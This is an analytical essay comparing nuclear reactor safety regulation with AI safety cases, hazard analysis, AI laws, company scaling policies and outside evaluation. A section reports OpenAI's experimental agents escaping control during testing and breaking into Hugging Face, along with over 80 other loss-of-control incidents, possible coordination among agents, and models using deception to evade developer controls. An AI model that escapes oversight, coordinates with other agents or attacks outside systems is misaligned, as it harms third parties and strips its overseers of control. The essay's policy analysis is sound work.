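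Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI researchers took up the idea in earnest in 2024. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin the design and revise it until the system is retired, whereas AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. The paper argues that an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, not because it stayed in the air during tests. It also finds that the cyber inability argument links a claim directly to evidence without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. Feakins and her colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a company uses the document merely to approve a decision it has already made.

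AI researchers can reply that aircraft engineers understand how design choices affect safety, while AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. That explains why developers rely on tests, but it also weakens their argument that a model is safe. Some of their early choices could also serve as evidence, such as training a model in a way that limits its knowledge of weapons.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing safety cases would harm developers' reasoning and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Wisakanto and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A developer who needs a positive conclusion may be tempted to define the system's use too narrowly. The NRC's staff made a similar error at Davis-Besse when they calculated the risk from cracked nozzles but left out the corroding lid. A reviewer who checks only the steps of an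 argument will miss this kind of error, so an outsider also needs the freedom to challenge the argument's scope.

### Hazard analysis without probabilities

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that needs neither failure rates nor probabilities. STPA treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the people, teams and software that control the system, showing the commands each gives and the feedback each receives.

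In the third stage, analysts consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe: nobody gives it, someone gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Finally, they look for what might cause each of these. This analysis can catch problems that a list of possible part failures would miss, such as the misleading instruments that led operators at Three Mile Island to cut back working pumps.

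Mylius applied the method to an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) doing research inside an AI company. One command in the analysis was the order to shut the agent down after it tried to leak data. That order might come too late. Because the analysis covered the people and software around the model, nobody had to understand the model's inner workings. The method also takes fairly little labor. In a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if they had been discovered earlier.

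STPA cannot show whether a system meets a numerical limit, and like a PRA it cannot prove that its list of hazards is complete. It also identifies many possible failures without estimating how likely each one is, so a developer with little time may fix the wrong ones first. But some fixes are worth making almost regardless of how likely the failure is. If a company discovers that nobody on the night shift has the authority to shut down a misbehaving agent, it can give someone that authority without knowing how often the agent will misbehave.

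## What AI laws and company policies accept as evidence

Laws and company policies determine whether an AI developer must use any of these methods and how convincing the results must be. They can differ from the nuclear standard in how safe the system must be, how certain that safety must be, who must prove it, and whether cost counts.

### Three sets of rules and a company policy

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the few companies that supply the most advanced general-purpose models. These companies can choose to meet those duties by following the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company that signs the code must define in advance how much of each large-scale risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if the risks stay within those limits. It must also leave a safety margin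 for errors in its tests and estimates. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose the limits themselves, but that setting them early keeps companies from relaxing them when a release is due. According to the law firm BCLP, companies that sign send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. They do not need the office's approval, but the European Commission can later require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

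California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets no acceptable level of risk. Developers' main duties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), are to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophe, roughly, as one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that promises less runs less legal risk. An analysis for the California Assembly called the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

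New York came closer to requiring a level of safety. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws now require identical frameworks and reports. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office might eventually use that power to define what counts as good evidence.

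The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, goes into more detail about evidence than either state law. It describes the "strong argument" a developer should be able to make about each dangerous ability. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, for example, the developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This resembles the burden on a reactor applicant, but Anthropic offers these standards as recommendations for the whole industry and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does commit to publishing a risk report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is good enough.

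In February 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training a model that crossed a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can show the risk is contained, while its own protections are weaker than theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

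These clauses release Anthropic from its promise to delay when there is doubt about its competitors. A reactor applicant, by contrast, can't run the reactor while its safety is in doubt. Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable for a company acting alone. The NRC avoids the problem because its rules bind every owner, and nobody can get a license by pointing to a more dangerous plant elsewhere.

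Other developers have kept similar discretion. OpenAI said in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 called for a safety case before the release of a model with certain dangerous abilities, but left the company to judge the safety case itself.

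| Rule | How safe? | How sure? | Who must prove it? | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Adequate protection | Reasonable assurance | The applicant, before the plant runs | Only for protection beyond the minimum |
| EU code | Within limits the company sets in advance | Enough to leave a safety margin | The company, in a report before release | The company decides when it sets its limits |
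| California and New York | No level set | No standard set | The developer publishes its approach; the state must prove a violation | The developer decides |
| Anthropic | Benefits justify the risks | A "strong argument" is recommended | Its own staff, with some outside review | Yes, and so can competitors' conduct |

### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met one of its thresholds before observing what the threshold describes. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could bring on other dangers before developers have protections ready. One way to meet it is for progress to run at twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81,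 the same as two normal years. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. The policy covers a doubling that the company can "observe or expect", so the doubling need not have happened yet.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly. In August it reported that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher true figure plausible. As with the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary, the public version sounded more certain than the full analysis.

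Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows the later changes through Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In a November 9 document on its newest model, it had said that it did not think this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain.

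METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had published its own assessment on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. Using an index of benchmark scores, they estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. In a separate review of Anthropic's August report, METR agreed that the company's July models posed low risk but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

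The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so no one could use it to prove that progress had doubled or that it had not. The outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic made it easier to err on the side of caution by counting expectations as evidence. It had good reason to, since benchmark scores measure the results of past research, and a company that waits for them may act too late. The AEC likewise required emergency cooling before any large pipe had broken.

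However, a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The filing does not identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's work, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That worry is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers unable to test the conclusion, as the Navy's classified records did in the dispute over reactor shutdown systems.

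In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used METR's assessment to conclude that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the project. She also estimated how much faster the company's researchers must be working. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so doubling overall progress through software alone might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights these two equally, labor must speed up by the square of the improvement, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raised this to about 10 because easy discoveries run out.

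Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12, but the agreement between this figure and the calculated one is weaker support than it appears. Each step of the calculation allows a wide range of answers, and METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Anthropic does not have to stop anything when it crosses the threshold. It plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for threats, do ambitious security research, and test its models' behavior more thoroughly. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model over the threshold. It is unclear whether that duty now applies, because Anthropic says its overall progress has met the threshold but its newest model has not. By contrast, if the NRC finds that a plant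 lacks adequate protection, it must secure that protection regardless of cost.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, experimental AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the agents had gone rogue during testing, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. It has also tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents.

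The break-in resembles a reactor precursor, an event that completes part of a sequence leading to disaster. The agents escaped OpenAI's control and attacked an outside company. A catastrophe would have required more, such as an attack on a vital system that nobody could stop in time. A reactor analyst would score the event by estimating the chance that the remaining defenses would fail, but nobody has the records to do this for AI agents. The event is still a warning for risk models, because if agents can work together, an analyst who treats them as independent will underestimate the chance that many misbehave at once.

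On November 16 California sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the company tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The wording resembles that of the Atomic Energy Act, but here the burden of proof is on the state, which accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of deceiving the public. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

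The state's main evidence, as reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), is that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. This supports Bonta's claim only if enough of those incidents happened before July and resembled the break-in. The count is also little help in estimating how often agents escape control without the number of tests. Eighty incidents in 80,000 tests would be one in 1,000, while 80 in 8 million would be one in 100,000. The state says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

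According to The Straits Times, OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faced it. This reply may help OpenAI argue it was no more careless than its rivals, but a problem known throughout the industry is also easier to foresee.

Reactor analysts could study precursors because plants had reported thousands of events that hurt nobody. SB 53 requires AI developers to report much less. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident it defines involve actual injury or other harm. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, which counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. A developer could have many near misses without having to report them.

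### Outside evaluators and resident inspectors

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying Anthropic offered "unprecedented access to internal data" for its assessment. The NRC, by contrast, has a legal right of access to nuclear plants and normally posts at least two resident inspectors at each. Its regulations give inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid the owner to announce their arrival unless they ask. The NRC publishes the inspectors' findings and can order a plant to shut down.

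METR works at Anthropic by agreement and cannot order it to do anything. Anthropic can redact any non-public information, although METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's assessment was also smaller in scale, taking about 27 person-weeks over eleven weeks, while two resident inspectors spend roughly 100 person-weeks a year at one plant.

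METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and METR publicly disagreed with the company about the August report. That is good evidence of independence. But an evaluator that depends on an invitation has a reason to avoid offending the developer, which can choose someone else next time. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but suggested that Congress demand to see the full report.

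Inspectors with legal access can still miss a problem. The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse in the years when acid was corroding through the reactor's lid.

### What reactor licensing depends on

The phrase "reasonable assurance" matters in nuclear regulation because a company cannot run a reactor until an agency with its own technical staff agrees that the evidence is good enough. California and New York have given no agency that power over AI models, so copying the phrase into AI law would achieve little by itself.

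The NRC also oversees fewer than 100 operating power reactors, nearly all of two types, so a lesson from one plant often applies to others. Customers use AI models in many ways that nobody has tested, and a licensing review that took years would outlast the model. A regulator could instead license the developer or review a family of models together. Anthropic suggests in its policy that one analysis might cover a broad category of models.

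The NRC also publishes most of an applicant's safety analysis and its staff's review, and opponents can ask for a hearing. In the emergency cooling dispute, critics used this kind of public record to question the AEC's witnesses. SB 53 requires AI developers to publish their frameworks, but they send summaries of certain catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. The law gives outsiders no hearing at which to dispute them. A detailed analysis of safeguards could help attackers, so developers have some good reasons for secrecy, but a regulator could still let independent experts examine the analysis in confidence.

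### Who should bear the doubt

Supporters of licensing want the developers of the most capable models to prove in advance that they are safe. A developer knows more about its model than anyone else and profits from it, while the public bears much of the risk, so doubt should count against release. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

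Opponents reply that nobody knows how to prove a general-purpose model safe, so a strict burden of proof could stop useful models or produce paperwork that only large companies can afford. The AEC's record partly supports them, since the agency overlooked important dangers when it chose which accidents to assume. But its rules required the containment that held at Three Mile Island, so an imperfect test can still provide valuable protection.

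Some people would wait for stronger evidence of harm before regulating AI. Rules written too early may address the wrong danger, as the AEC's did when they concentrated on a break in the largest pipe, and delaying useful technology also does harm. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on empirical study of how AI was developing. A rare disaster may provide no direct evidence until it happens, though, and years without one are weak evidence of safety. Waiting is easier to defend if developers must report near misses, because otherwise much of the evidence will never reach the people waiting for it.

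Liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them choose their own safeguards. Insurers could charge careless companies more, and courts can compel a company to hand over documents. But nuclear history suggests that liability works less well for the largest accidents. In the 1950s private insurers would cover less than 1 percent of the property damage in the AEC's worst case. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less once the possible damage exceeds that amount. Liability is better suited to accidents on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in.

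Advocates of resilience want society to be able to withstand attacks and accidents no matter which AI system causes them, for example by fixing software flaws, screening orders for dangerous biological materials and keeping backup systems for power grids. These measures help even when developers ignore the rules, and they do not require anyone to predict which model will be dangerous. Critics reply that the public would pay for risks that developers create, and that some harms could be too sudden or too large to absorb. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required detailed emergency plans for much the same reason that people now recommend resilience, but plant owners still had to prove that their reactors were safe.
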